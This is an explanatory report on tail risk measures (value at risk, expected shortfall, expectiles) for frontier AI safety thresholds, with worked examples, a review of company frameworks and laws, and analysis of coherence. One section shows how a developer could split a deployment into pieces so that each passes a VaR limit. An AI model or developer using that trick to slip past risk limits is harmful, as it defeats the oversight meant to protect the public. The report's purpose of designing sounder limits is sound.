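# Tail risk measures for frontier AI safety thresholds, and whether they can be backtested

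## Frontier AI thresholds and the losses they are meant to limit

Frontier AI safety frameworks are published policies in which developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models explain how they will keep the risk of catastrophe from those models acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of them, which go by names such as responsible scaling policy or preparedness framework. Most of these policies rely on thresholds, which developers set in advance. A model that crosses a threshold needs extra safeguards before the company goes on to train, use or release it. At the 2024 AI summit in South Korea, sixteen companies promised to set out the points at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation, as quoted in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung,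 2024).

Setting a threshold for frontier AI means judging harm that has not happened. Over the next year, a model might do nothing worse than give bad advice, or it might help criminals shut down a hospital network or help someone make a pathogen. A tail risk measure summarizes the rare and severe end of that range as one number, which can be compared with a limit. Bank regulators long relied on value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. They later moved to expected shortfall, the average loss on those days, which reflects how severe the losses are but is harder to check against results. Anyone who wants a numerical limit for AI faces the same choice, with far less data on past harm.

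### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of computation used to train a model, above which extra requirements apply. The EU AI Act, for example, classifies general-purpose models above 10²⁵ floating-point operations as posing "systemic risk" and places heavier duties on their providers. Developers can forecast training compute early, which makes it a useful filter, but it is a poor guide to danger because it leaves out what the model can do, who can use it and what safeguards are in place.

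A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can work on its own to discover weaknesses that defenders do not yet know about, and can turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level, and the designation required the company to put stronger safeguards in place.

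A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. Koessler and colleagues found no clear example at an AI company, so they turned to older industries. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. They suggest that an AI version might cap the increase, in percentage points, in the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage.

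They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but much harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They advise using a risk threshold to set the capability threshold. A company would first decide how much risk is too much. It would then build a risk model, which maps the steps from a model's abilities to actual harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which risk would exceed the limit. Reaching that level would trigger safeguards. Quantifying risk therefore matters even to a developer that tests only capabilities, because otherwise it is hard to explain why the capability threshold is set where it is.

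### What a loss distribution has to specify

Let L be the uncertain amount of harm over a stated period. The loss distribution is the set of probabilities someone assigns to the amounts L might take. A very crude distribution for a single model might give a 97% chance of no serious harm in the coming year, a 2.9% chance of $200 million in damage and a 0.1% chance of $50 billion. A realistic one would include many more amounts, and for AI much of it would rest on expert judgement.

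The probabilities mean little until someone has defined the outcomes they refer to, which standard risk management does first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that the planning stage determines which impacts an organisation emphasises and how it decides that a risk is acceptable.

Anyone setting a threshold must decide whose harm counts and what unit to measure it in. A bank's value at risk covers the bank's own losses. Koessler and colleagues set aside a developer's financial, legal and reputational losses and consider harm to the public, much of which would never appear in the developer's accounts. The usual candidates for the unit are deaths and dollars, and combining them in one distribution requires putting a price on a life. Lawmakers in California and New York avoided this by setting a separate figure for each.

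The strictness of a risk limit depends on the period it covers. The aviation limit applies to a single hour of flight, so a fleet that only just meets it has about a 1% chance of a catastrophic failure over ten million flight-hours. British nuclear regulators measure risk per plant-year. They regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. A language model has no obvious equivalent of the flight-hour, and a system could meet an annual limit but fail one set over its whole working life.

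It also matters whether the distribution describes one model or the whole industry. Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for all developers, on the grounds that society bears the risk of the whole ecosystem. This is partly right, because a cap on each model's risk does not cap the total if the number of models keeps growing. But a developer who considers only its own marginal contribution can find it small even when the total is alarming.

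The last thing to settle is the baseline: all the harm of a given type, or only what AI adds. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the added harm. For each route that a cyberattack might take, they multiply three quantities:

- the number of attempts in a year
- the probability that an attempt succeeds
- the harm from one success

They do this once with AI and once without, then sum the differences over all the routes. They scale the total according to how the developer releases the model, because weights that anyone can download may expose the world to more harm than a monitored interface does. The researchers make clear that most of the inputs are their own illustrative guesses.

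The choice of baseline can decide whether an AI system stays within a limit on added harm. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Reported losses are far lower, with the FBI's complaint centre recording $16.6 billion in 2024. If an AI system raised cyber harm by 1%, it would add $5 billion a year on the global estimate and $166 million on the FBI's figure. It would therefore exceed a limit of $1 billion a year in added harm under the first baseline but not the second.

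### What laws and company frameworks specify

According to Anterola and colleagues' summary, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risks as those that materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident, so a series of separate $100 million attacks would not reach the $1 billion threshold, whatever their yearly total. The definition specifies an amount of harm but no numerical probability. SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear exactly what counts as a violation.

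European law comes closer to requiring a full risk threshold. Under the AI Act, measures to manage systemic risk must account for both its severity and its probability. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to set their own criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on "systemic risk acceptance determination" and sorts risks into tiers for cyber offense, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May to show how its practices align with SB 53 and the Code, and kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

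Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July, and the company still listed it as current on December 2, 2026. One of its thresholds covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic recommends that developers whose systems pass this threshold make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". It does not say how large an increase would count as significant. The company uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents.

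The same policy has a more exact threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic counts as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. This threshold measures speed and does not estimate the harm that might follow. It also leaves plenty of room for judgement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met it.

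OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more definite about the size of the harm, which it counts as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. This threshold is far higher than SB 53's, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell what probability of such harm the company would accept. The framework may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was under way after Astra came near the Critical level, and two weeks later OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level.

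Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, appeared in April and also relies on capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says its risk assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". Of the three companies' thresholds, the one for cyberattacks in DeepMind's previous version, 3.0, comes closest to a risk measure. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm has a precise meaning, the average loss weighted by probability, and "additional" means harm beyond what would be expected without the model's help. DeepMind gave no figure for this additional harm.

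The broadest evidence on whether anyone has supplied such a figure comes from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation. They graded the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. One criterion was whether a company expresses the risk it will tolerate as a product of probability and severity, and none did. OpenAI and Magic earned 10% on it for putting rough numbers on severe harm, and Meta earned 10% for hoping that others would help to quantify risks and benefits. xAI also named an amount, more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, but did not set a probability-weighted limit. None of the tolerances that the researchers describe specifies a tail level, the probability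 cut-off that separates ordinary outcomes from the worst 1% or 0.1%.

These grades apply to documents, and a company may do more in private than it publishes, or less than it promises. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, but the finding still holds because the table of thresholds in version 3.4 contains neither an acceptable probability of harm nor a tail level. The rewrite introduced regular risk reports, which Anthropic said would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states its main claims in words rather than numbers. One heading reads "Expected harm from known misalignment is low", and another describes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely". It would be hard for an outsider to hold the company to either phrase, since people disagree about how small a chance "very unlikely"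 is.

### Safety cases and backtests

To show that a system falls within a limit, a developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Stelling and colleagues explain that for frontier AI, the argument is typically that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that controls would prevent the harm anyway, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. An acceptable level of safety has to be defined by some limit, and a numerical limit has to be set on some measure.

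Banks also check their risk forecasts by backtesting, a statistical comparison of past forecasts with what then happened. A bank that forecasts the loss it should exceed on one day in a hundred can expect two or three such days in a trading year of 250. If it has ten, the forecasts were probably too low. An AI developer gets no such feedback. If it puts the chance of a billion-dollar incident at one in a thousand per year and the true chance is ten times higher, it is still more likely than not to go sixty years without one.

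Any numerical limit on catastrophic AI risk raises two questions. The first is which measure the limit should use. A limit on the chance of losing more than $1 billion would treat a worst case of $50 billion the same as one of $500 billion, while other measures would distinguish between them. The second is whether anyone can find out if the estimate behind the limit is wrong.

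## Five measures of tail risk, applied to one example

Suppose a developer's analysts estimate the harm that one model could cause over the coming year. They put a 99.5% chance on no catastrophe, a 0.4% chance on a catastrophe costing $1 billion and a 0.1% chance on one costing $1 trillion. These figures are fictional and, for now, leave out smaller harms. But they show why frontier AI risk is awkward to measure, since nearly all the expected harm comes from one very unlikely event and the most likely outcome by far is no harm at all.

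Real estimates often start from how many catastrophes might happen and how bad each would be. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) borrows a model from insurance in which catastrophes arrive at random at some average rate, and each causes a loss drawn from its own distribution. The year's harm L is the sum of those losses. The example simplifies that model by allowing at most one catastrophe a year. The catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of happening, and if it does, it has an 80% chance of costing $1 billion and a 20% chance of costing $1 trillion.

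### Exceedance probability and expected harm

The exceedance probability is the chance that the loss is at least a stated amount x:

P(L ≥ x)

In the example, the chance of losing at least $1 billion is 0.5%, and the chance of losing at least $1 trillion is 0.1%. Someone has to choose the loss threshold x in advance. The aviation limit similarly caps the probability of a fixed event. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) converts that limit into one catastrophe every 114,155 aircraft-years.

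Expected harm is the probability-weighted average loss:

E[L] = sum of (amount × probability)

In this example, the expected loss is 0.004 × $1 billion + 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1.004 billion. The trillion-dollar event accounts for 99.6% of it. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected loss for each route a cyberattack might take.

Expected harm is easy to misread. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends guiding deployment decisions with statements about whether "the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion". In the example, expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion, but the chance of any damage in the year is one in 200.

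### Value at risk

Value at risk at tail level α is the smallest loss level that L stays at or below with probability at least α:

VaR(α) = the smallest ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ α

*Risk Measures* (Danielsson, 2025) traces value-at-risk to J.P. Morgan in 1994, when the chairman wanted a single figure for the bank's risk in time for a 4:15 meeting.

At α = 0.99 the example has a VaR of zero, because the chance of no loss is 99.5%, which is more than 99%. At α = 0.999 it has a VaR of $1 billion, because exactly 99.9% of the probability lies at or below that amount. The size of the trillion-dollar event affects neither figure. As Danielsson points out, a VaR of $1,000 is consistent with a worst loss of $1,001 or $10 million.

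A small change in probability can also make VaR jump. If the chance of the trillion-dollar event were 0.11% instead of 0.1%, the 99.9% VaR would go from $1 billion to $1 trillion, since only 99.89% of the probability would lie at or below $1 billion. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe to within a hundredth of a percentage point, so two careful analysts could easily report figures a thousand times apart.

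VaR can also fall without a meaningful reduction in risk. A safeguard that prevented every billion-dollar incident but did nothing about the trillion-dollar one would cut the 99.9% VaR to zero while reducing expected harm by only 0.4%. Danielsson describes how traders can deliberately produce a similar effect by buying protection against losses around the VaR and covering the cost by selling protection against deeper ones. This lowers the reported VaR but increases the potential for a very large loss.

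### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. It also goes by conditional value at risk (CVaR), tail VaR and expected tail loss. The usual formula averages VaR over every level beyond α:

ES(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from α to 1

In the example, the worst 1% of outcomes consists of 0.5 percentage points with no loss, 0.4 points with a loss of $1 billion and 0.1 points with a loss of $1 trillion. The 99% ES is the average loss over that 1%, which is $100.4 billion. The worst 0.1% contains only the trillion-dollar event, so the 99.9% ES is $1 trillion.

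The common description of ES as the average loss given that the loss reaches the VaR is correct for a smooth distribution but not for this example. The 99% VaR is zero and no outcome is below zero, so this average covers every outcome and equals the expected harm, $1.004 billion, which is a hundredth of the correct ES. Averaging only the losses above zero gives $200.8 billion, twice the correct ES.

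Oliveira (2026), in *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions*, explains that the two definitions can disagree when losses are discrete. In the example, zero loss has a probability of 99.5%, and the worst 1% of outcomes includes only half a percentage point of that. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* says the measure "splits the atom" of probability at the VaR. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, give a correction term that turns the shortcut's $1.004 billion into $100.4 billion. AI risk models built from a list of scenarios produce discrete distributions, so ES calculations for AI will probably need the correction.

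There is a second way to write ES, which Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, introduced:

ES(α) = the minimum over c of { c + E[max(L − c, 0)] / (1 − α) }

This can be read as choosing a reserve c to set aside against losses. The total is the reserve plus a penalty of 1/(1 − α) times the expected loss beyond the reserve. ES is the lowest possible total, and VaR is the reserve that gives it, or the smallest such reserve if there are several.

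At the 99% level, the multiplier is 100. A reserve of zero gives 100 × $1.004 billion = $100.4 billion. A reserve of $1 billion gives $1 billion + 100 × 0.001 × $999 billion = $100.9 billion, and larger reserves give higher totals. The total is therefore lowest at a reserve of zero, which is the VaR. At 99.9%, every reserve from $1 billion to $1 trillion gives a total of $1 trillion, and the smallest of these reserves, $1 billion, is the VaR.

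With this form, an analyst can find ES without finding VaR first, and can apply it to simulated losses by replacing the expectation with an average over the simulations. The 1999 paper assumed continuous losses. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* covers discrete losses, which arise from scenarios and finite samples.

### The expectile

The expectile at level τ is the amount e that balances losses above it against losses below it, with the two sides weighted unequally:

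τ × E[max(L − e, 0)] = (1 − τ) × E[max(e − L, 0)]

When τ is one half, the weights are equal and the expectile is the mean. At τ = 0.99, each dollar above e counts 99 times as much as a dollar below it. Emmer and colleagues also define the expectile as the value that minimises a weighted average of squared errors, which leads to the same equation.

For the example, measuring in billions and looking for a solution between 1 and 1,000:

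0.99 × 0.001 × (1,000 − e) = 0.01 × [0.995e + 0.004(e − 1)]

This gives e ≈ 90.2, so the 99% expectile is about $90 billion. Averaged over all outcomes, the loss exceeds that level by $0.91 billion and falls short of it by $90.1 billion, 99 times as much.

The $90 billion expectile is hard to explain to a board or a regulator. Its τ of 0.99 is a ratio of weights, not the share of outcomes below the expectile, which is 99.9%. The expectile attracts interest mainly because it avoids certain weaknesses of VaR and ES in how risks combine and how forecasts can be scored.

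### A worst case ten times larger

Now suppose that the analysts revise the worst case from $1 trillion to $10 trillion and leave every probability as it was.

| Measure | Worst case $1 trillion | Worst case $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Expected harm | $1.004 billion | $10.004 billion |
| VaR, 99% | $0 | $0 |
| VaR, 99.9% | $1 billion | $1 billion |
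| ES, 99% | $100.4 billion | $1,000.4 billion |
| ES, 99.9% | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Expectile, 99% | $90.2 billion | $901.6 billion |

Expected harm, ES and the expectile all rise about tenfold. VaR does not change at either level, and neither does the chance of losing at least $1 billion. An exceedance probability would change if x were high enough. For example, the chance of losing at least $5 trillion rises from zero to 0.1%. A regulator could set limits at several values of x to cover more of the distribution, but would have to think of the larger amounts in advance.

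### When harm is rarer than the tail

The 99% ES is exactly 100 times expected harm in both columns of the table. This follows from the definition whenever the probability of harm is 1% or less, and it is important for AI.

Let L be zero or positive, and let p be the chance of any loss at all. Suppose that p is no more than 1 − α. Then VaR(u) is zero for every level u up to 1 − p, which includes every level up to α. The integral of VaR from α to 1 is therefore the same as the integral from 0 to 1, because the missing stretch contributes nothing. The average of VaR over all levels from 0 to 1 is simply the mean. So:

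ES(α) = E[L] / (1 − α), if P(L > 0) ≤ 1 − α

The divisor is the same for every system, so under this condition ES ranks systems exactly as expected harm does. A $100 billion limit on the 99% ES is then equivalent to a $1 billion limit on expected harm.

A model with a 0.5% chance of causing $200 billion in damage and a model with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $100 trillion both have an expected harm of $1 billion and a 99% ES of $100 billion. ES is therefore no stricter than expected harm about the more extreme outcome. The 99% expectile does distinguish the two models, at about $66 billion for the first and $99 billion for the second, but as harm becomes rarer it too approaches a fixed multiple of expected harm.

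Raising the tail level to 99.9% restores the difference between the models. The ES is then $200 billion for the model with the more likely, smaller catastrophe and $1 trillion for the other. So a 99% level borrowed from banking, where losses are frequent, may be too low for a harm with a one-in-a-thousand chance per year. But at a higher level, the result depends on distinguishing between probabilities that are very small and very poorly known.

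The same effect appears in research on trucking routes for hazardous materials, where accident probabilities are usually between one in 100 million and one in a million per mile. In *Value-at-Risk and Conditional Value-at-Risk Minimization for Hazardous Materials Routing*, Toumazis, Kwon and Batta state a theorem that, up to some tail level, the route with the lowest ES also has the lowest expected harm. In their case study of the highway network around Albany, New York, the two routes were the same up to α = 0.999991.

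VaR did worse because the lowest available VaR was zero up to α = 0.999977, so the method picked an arbitrary route, which the researchers warn "may not be safe at all". At the same level, ES falls back on expected harm, which they count in its favour. This is a fair point that also applies to AI, since ES still gives a sensible measure if someone sets the tail level too low, whereas VaR becomes zero.

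### Counting ordinary losses

ES and expected harm can rank models in opposite orders once L includes everyday harm, because some loss then occurs in most years. A model that contributes to exactly $2 billion of fraud every year and never causes a catastrophe has an expected harm of $2 billion, about twice that of the model in the running example. Its 99% ES is also $2 billion, about a fiftieth of the running example's $100.4 billion.

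Whether L should include everyday harm depends on the baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues report that developers choose different baselines, including human performance. Subtracting a baseline is simple with expected harm because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages. Anterola and colleagues rely on this to estimate added harm.

The ES of a model's added harm can differ from the amount the model adds to the world's ES. Suppose that disasters unrelated to AI cost the world $1 trillion in one year out of a hundred and nothing in the others, so that the world's 99% ES is $1 trillion. If the model from the running example is added, and its catastrophes are independent of these disasters, the world's ES rises by only $1.004 billion, because the worst 1% of years still consists almost entirely of years with one of the other disasters. The ES of the model's added harm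 alone is $100.4 billion. A developer could honestly report either figure as the model's contribution to tail risk, so a limit on "additional expected shortfall" has to specify which calculation it means. Expected harm is $1.004 billion under both calculations.

### Heavy tails

So far the worst case has been a number that someone wrote down. Many kinds of disaster have no obvious largest size, and statisticians often describe them with a power law, in which the chance of exceeding x falls as a fixed power of x:

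P(L > x) = (θ/x)^k, for x of at least θ

Here θ is the smallest loss and k is the tail index. A lower k means a heavier tail. At k = 0.65, a loss ten times larger is only about 4.5 times rarer, so each tenfold step up in size adds more to the mean than the step before, and the total grows without limit. The mean is infinite whenever k is 1 or less.

*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects estimates of the index from several fields: 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber risk and from nuclear power accidents, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and below 1 for deaths in pandemics. If the mean is infinite, ES is also infinite, and the expectile is undefined because its equation needs a finite mean. VaR remains finite at every level below 100%. The sample average does not converge, so running a simulation for longer tends to give a higher estimate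 of expected harm.

One objection to infinite-mean models is that real losses are bounded, because property is finite and deaths cannot exceed the population. Chen and Wang accept this but argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better, and that capping the losses can give "varying or even misleading results". A calculation shows how much the cap can matter. It uses a power law with k = 0.65 and a smallest loss of $1 million, and counts any loss above the cap as equal to the cap.

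| Measure | Cap of $1 trillion | Cap of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $0.36 billion | $1.8 billion |
| ES, 99% | $34 billion | $178 billion |
| VaR, 99% | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |

Raising the cap a hundredfold multiplies expected harm and ES by about five, even though the probability of every loss below $1 trillion is the same in both versions. No realistic amount of data would show which cap is right. VaR is stable only because it leaves out the uncertain part of the distribution.

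How far this carries over to AI is uncertain. The cyber index comes from past losses, most of which occurred before capable AI agents existed, and there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes to fit. Even for established cases, *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) cautions that one can never be sure that an infinite-mean model generated a real dataset.

But whether or not the true mean is infinite, the largest event on the analysts' list can determine nearly all of an AI risk estimate, as the trillion-dollar event does in the running example. Carpenter and colleagues argue that for frontier AI the relevant events cannot even be fully listed, so expected harm and ES will partly depend on which events the analysts imagined. It would help if developers published the largest loss they considered, and the result recalculated with that loss ten times larger.

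### Value at risk and expected shortfall in a simulated AI workflow

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, applies VaR and ES to losses from AI directly. The paper's answer to missing data is to borrow a "lookalike" distribution from something comparable, such as older warehouse machinery, and adjust it for AI. One adjustment mixes in a small chance ε of an extreme failure:

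F_AI = (1 − ε) × F_lookalike + ε × F_extreme

Each F gives the probability that the outcome is no larger than a given amount. An alternative is to start from the distribution for the process without AI and refit it as records of AI failures come in.

Perrier tries this on an imaginary delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. AI replaces none of the stages, one of them or all three. The AI versions are usually better than what they replace, with a small chance of something much worse. For picking, the bad outcomes follow a power law. One simulation links the stages statistically, so that a bad forecast tends to go with slow picking. It produced these results, where higher totals are worse:

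| Setup | Mean | Chance of exceeding 30 | VaR, 95% | ES, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12.97 | 17% | 42.84 | 50.45 |
| AI in one stage | 10.86 | 11% | 37.78 | 44.82 |
| AI in all stages | 11.83 | 5% | 30.58 | 63.09 |

Full automation has the best VaR and the lowest chance of exceeding 30, but the worst ES. It is the only system that a VaR limit of 35 would allow and the only one that an ES limit of 60 would rule out. This is a less extreme version of the disagreement in the running example. AI makes moderately bad outcomes less common but the rare bad outcomes much worse.

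In a second simulation, each stage moves between states such as normal operation, minor failure and major failure. The measures agree in this simulation, with the 95% VaR rising from 91 without AI to 167 with full automation and ES rising from 130 to 211. Perrier concludes that adopting AI "typically lowers mean outcomes but introduces heavier tails", but here the mean also rises, from 39.57 to 43.94.

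We can learn little about real AI systems from these numbers, because Perrier assumed the chance and severity of extreme failures. The totals in the table also appear to add a percentage forecasting error to picking and delivery times, so they have no natural unit. If the power law for picking had a tail index of 1 or less, the true ES would be infinite, and the estimate of 63.09 would depend on how many times the simulation ran.

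An appendix suggests asking a language model for plausible failure data when real logs are scarce and treating its answers as "pseudo-observations". Those answers would be additional guesses about the tail, and someone could later mistake them for data.

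## Coherence: whether risks that pass separately also pass together

Regulators and developers find it easiest to limit risk one AI system or one company at a time, but the public bears the combined risk of all the systems. Whether separate limits also cap the total depends on the risk measure. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent.

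### The four axioms

Artzner and colleagues defined the risk of an unacceptable financial position as the smallest amount of extra capital that, prudently invested, would make it acceptable. Let ρ(L) be the risk of a loss L. Emmer and colleagues write the axioms as follows, for any losses L₁ and L₂, any fixed amount a and any h of zero or more:

- Monotonicity: if L₁ ≤ L₂ in every outcome, then ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂). A system that never does more harm than another cannot have a higher risk.
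- Translation invariance: ρ(L − a) = ρ(L) − a. Taking a fixed amount off every outcome lowers the risk by that amount.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(hL) = hρ(L). If every loss becomes h times as large, so does the risk.
- Subadditivity: ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂). The risk of a combination is at most the sum of the separate risks.

| Measure | Monotonicity | Translation invariance | Positive homogeneity | Subadditivity |
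|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceedance probability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Expected harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| VaR | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| ES | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expectile, τ of at least ½ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Exceedance probability fails three axioms, two of them because it is a percentage and not an amount of harm. The third failure, of subadditivity, matters more. If two systems are each certain to cause $600 million in damage, neither can reach $1 billion alone, but together they are certain to. Probabilities are subadditive when the limit is on an all-or-nothing event, because the chance that at least one of two catastrophes happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

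### Two systems that each pass

Suppose two AI systems each have a 0.6% chance per year of causing the same type of catastrophe, independently of each other. Each has a 99.4% chance of causing no loss, so its 99% VaR is zero.

The chance that neither causes a catastrophe is 0.994², or 98.804%, so the chance of at least one is 1.196%. Because this is more than 1%, the 99% VaR of the pair is one catastrophe, even though the VaR of each alone is zero.

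The 99% ES of each system is 0.006/0.01 = 0.6 catastrophes. For the pair, the worst 1% of outcomes consists of a 0.0036% chance of two catastrophes and a 0.9964% chance of one:

ES = (0.000036 × 2 + 0.009964 × 1) / 0.01 ≈ 1.004

This is less than 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, as subadditivity requires.

ES is subadditive, so if one system stays within a limit b₁ and another within b₂, the pair stays within b₁ + b₂. The pair can still exceed a limit that each system meets alone, as it would here with a limit of 0.7. To cap the total, a regulator can decide how much risk to accept overall and divide it among companies. VaR offers no such guarantee, even if every company's limit is zero. Ten independent systems like these would each have a 99% VaR of zero, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be 5.8%.

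Anthropic says it aims to quantify risk across all its deployed models. That would deal with this problem within one company, but someone else would still have to calculate the total across companies.

### Splitting a deployment to pass

A company can also exploit the failure of subadditivity. *The VaR at risk* (2021) proves that a holding company can reduce its total capital to zero if it may divide its risk among as many subsidiaries as it likes and each must hold capital equal to its VaR.

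An AI system with a 5% yearly chance of one catastrophe has a 99% VaR of one catastrophe. If the developer divides its uses into ten deployments, perhaps by industry or region, so that each accounts for half a percentage point of the risk, each deployment has a VaR of zero, although nothing about the system has changed. At the 99% level, dividing the probability of any loss equally among a hundred deployments is enough to bring every VaR to zero, because each can carry 1% of the probability.

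*Selected Topics and Recent Developments on Risk Measures* (Wang, 2016) describes the general problem of dividing a total loss among parties to minimize the sum of their risk measures. With a coherent measure, no division can bring that sum below the risk of the whole. In the example, the undivided system has an ES of one catastrophe, while the ten pieces have an ES of 0.5 each, or 5 in total.

But someone has to add up the risk from all the pieces. If the rule capped each deployment at 0.5, all ten pieces would pass even under ES, although the undivided system would fail. So a threshold needs a definition of what counts as one system, or a limit on the total risk from all of a developer's deployments.

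### Reserves, lives and scale

The axioms come from banking, and some make less sense than others when applied to deaths or damage to the public. Monotonicity is the least controversial, but using it to compare deaths with property damage requires measuring both in the same unit.

Translation invariance reflects the role of a reserve in banking, where setting aside $1 billion lets a bank absorb $1 billion more in losses. A reserve cannot offset deaths, and even for property damage, a compensation fund changes who pays without reducing society's loss. The axiom is still reasonable for measuring harm, because a system that is certain to cause ten more deaths a year should have an ES that is higher by ten.

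Counting benefits as negative losses is contentious. If a medical AI had a 99% ES of 20,000 deaths but also saved 1,000 lives every year without fail, its ES on net deaths would be 19,000. The developer could then make room for more catastrophic risk by saving more people, who might not be the people at risk. Weighing benefits against harms may be reasonable, but a threshold should specify whether it does so.

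Positive homogeneity means that doubling the size of every loss doubles the measured risk. It doesn't imply that doubling deployment always doubles risk. If a flaw strikes all users at once, doubling their number doubles the loss, and the ES of a system with a 0.6% chance of catastrophe goes from 0.6 to 1.2. If the new users instead bring a second, independent chance of the same catastrophe, the ES is 1.004, as for the pair of systems. If the existing users already include someone who would misuse the model as badly as possible, doubling their number may add little risk.

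A deeper problem is that a disaster twice as large can be more than twice as bad. Hospitals can cope with a certain number of casualties and then collapse, and a pandemic that killed everyone would leave nobody to recover. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, also find homogeneity questionable for banks, because a position that needs no extra capital would still need none after the bank had multiplied it by any factor. They prefer convex risk measures, which three sets of researchers proposed independently between 2000 and 2002. These keep monotonicity and translation invariance but replace the other two axioms with a weaker one:

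ρ(λL₁ + (1 − λ)L₂) ≤ λρ(L₁) + (1 − λ)ρ(L₂), for λ between 0 and 1

Convexity means that a blend of two risks is no riskier than the weighted average of the two. One convex measure is the logarithm of E[e^L], which gives large losses disproportionate weight. If L is counted in catastrophes, this measure is 0.0103 for one of the systems in the example. If the catastrophe were twice as large, it would be 0.0376, almost four times as much.

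Föllmer and Weber note that any two of convexity, homogeneity and subadditivity imply the third, so a convex measure that isn't homogeneous can't be subadditive either. This is a serious problem for anyone who sets limits system by system. Two systems that always fail together would have a risk of 0.0103 each but a joint risk of 0.0376, well above the sum. It seems better to keep a coherent measure and account for the extra severity in L, for instance by assigning four times the loss to a disaster twice as large.

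### When systems share a flaw

Many AI products run on the same few base models, so a single flaw could affect several of them at once. The table shows what happens to the pair of systems as their failures become more closely linked, with each system's chance of catastrophe held at 0.6%.

| How the systems fail | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Chance of two | VaR, 99% | ES, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
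| Independently | 1.196% | 0.004% | 1 | 1.004 |
| Half of each system's risk comes from a shared flaw | 0.899% | 0.301% | 0 | 1.2 |
| Always together | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0 | 1.2 |

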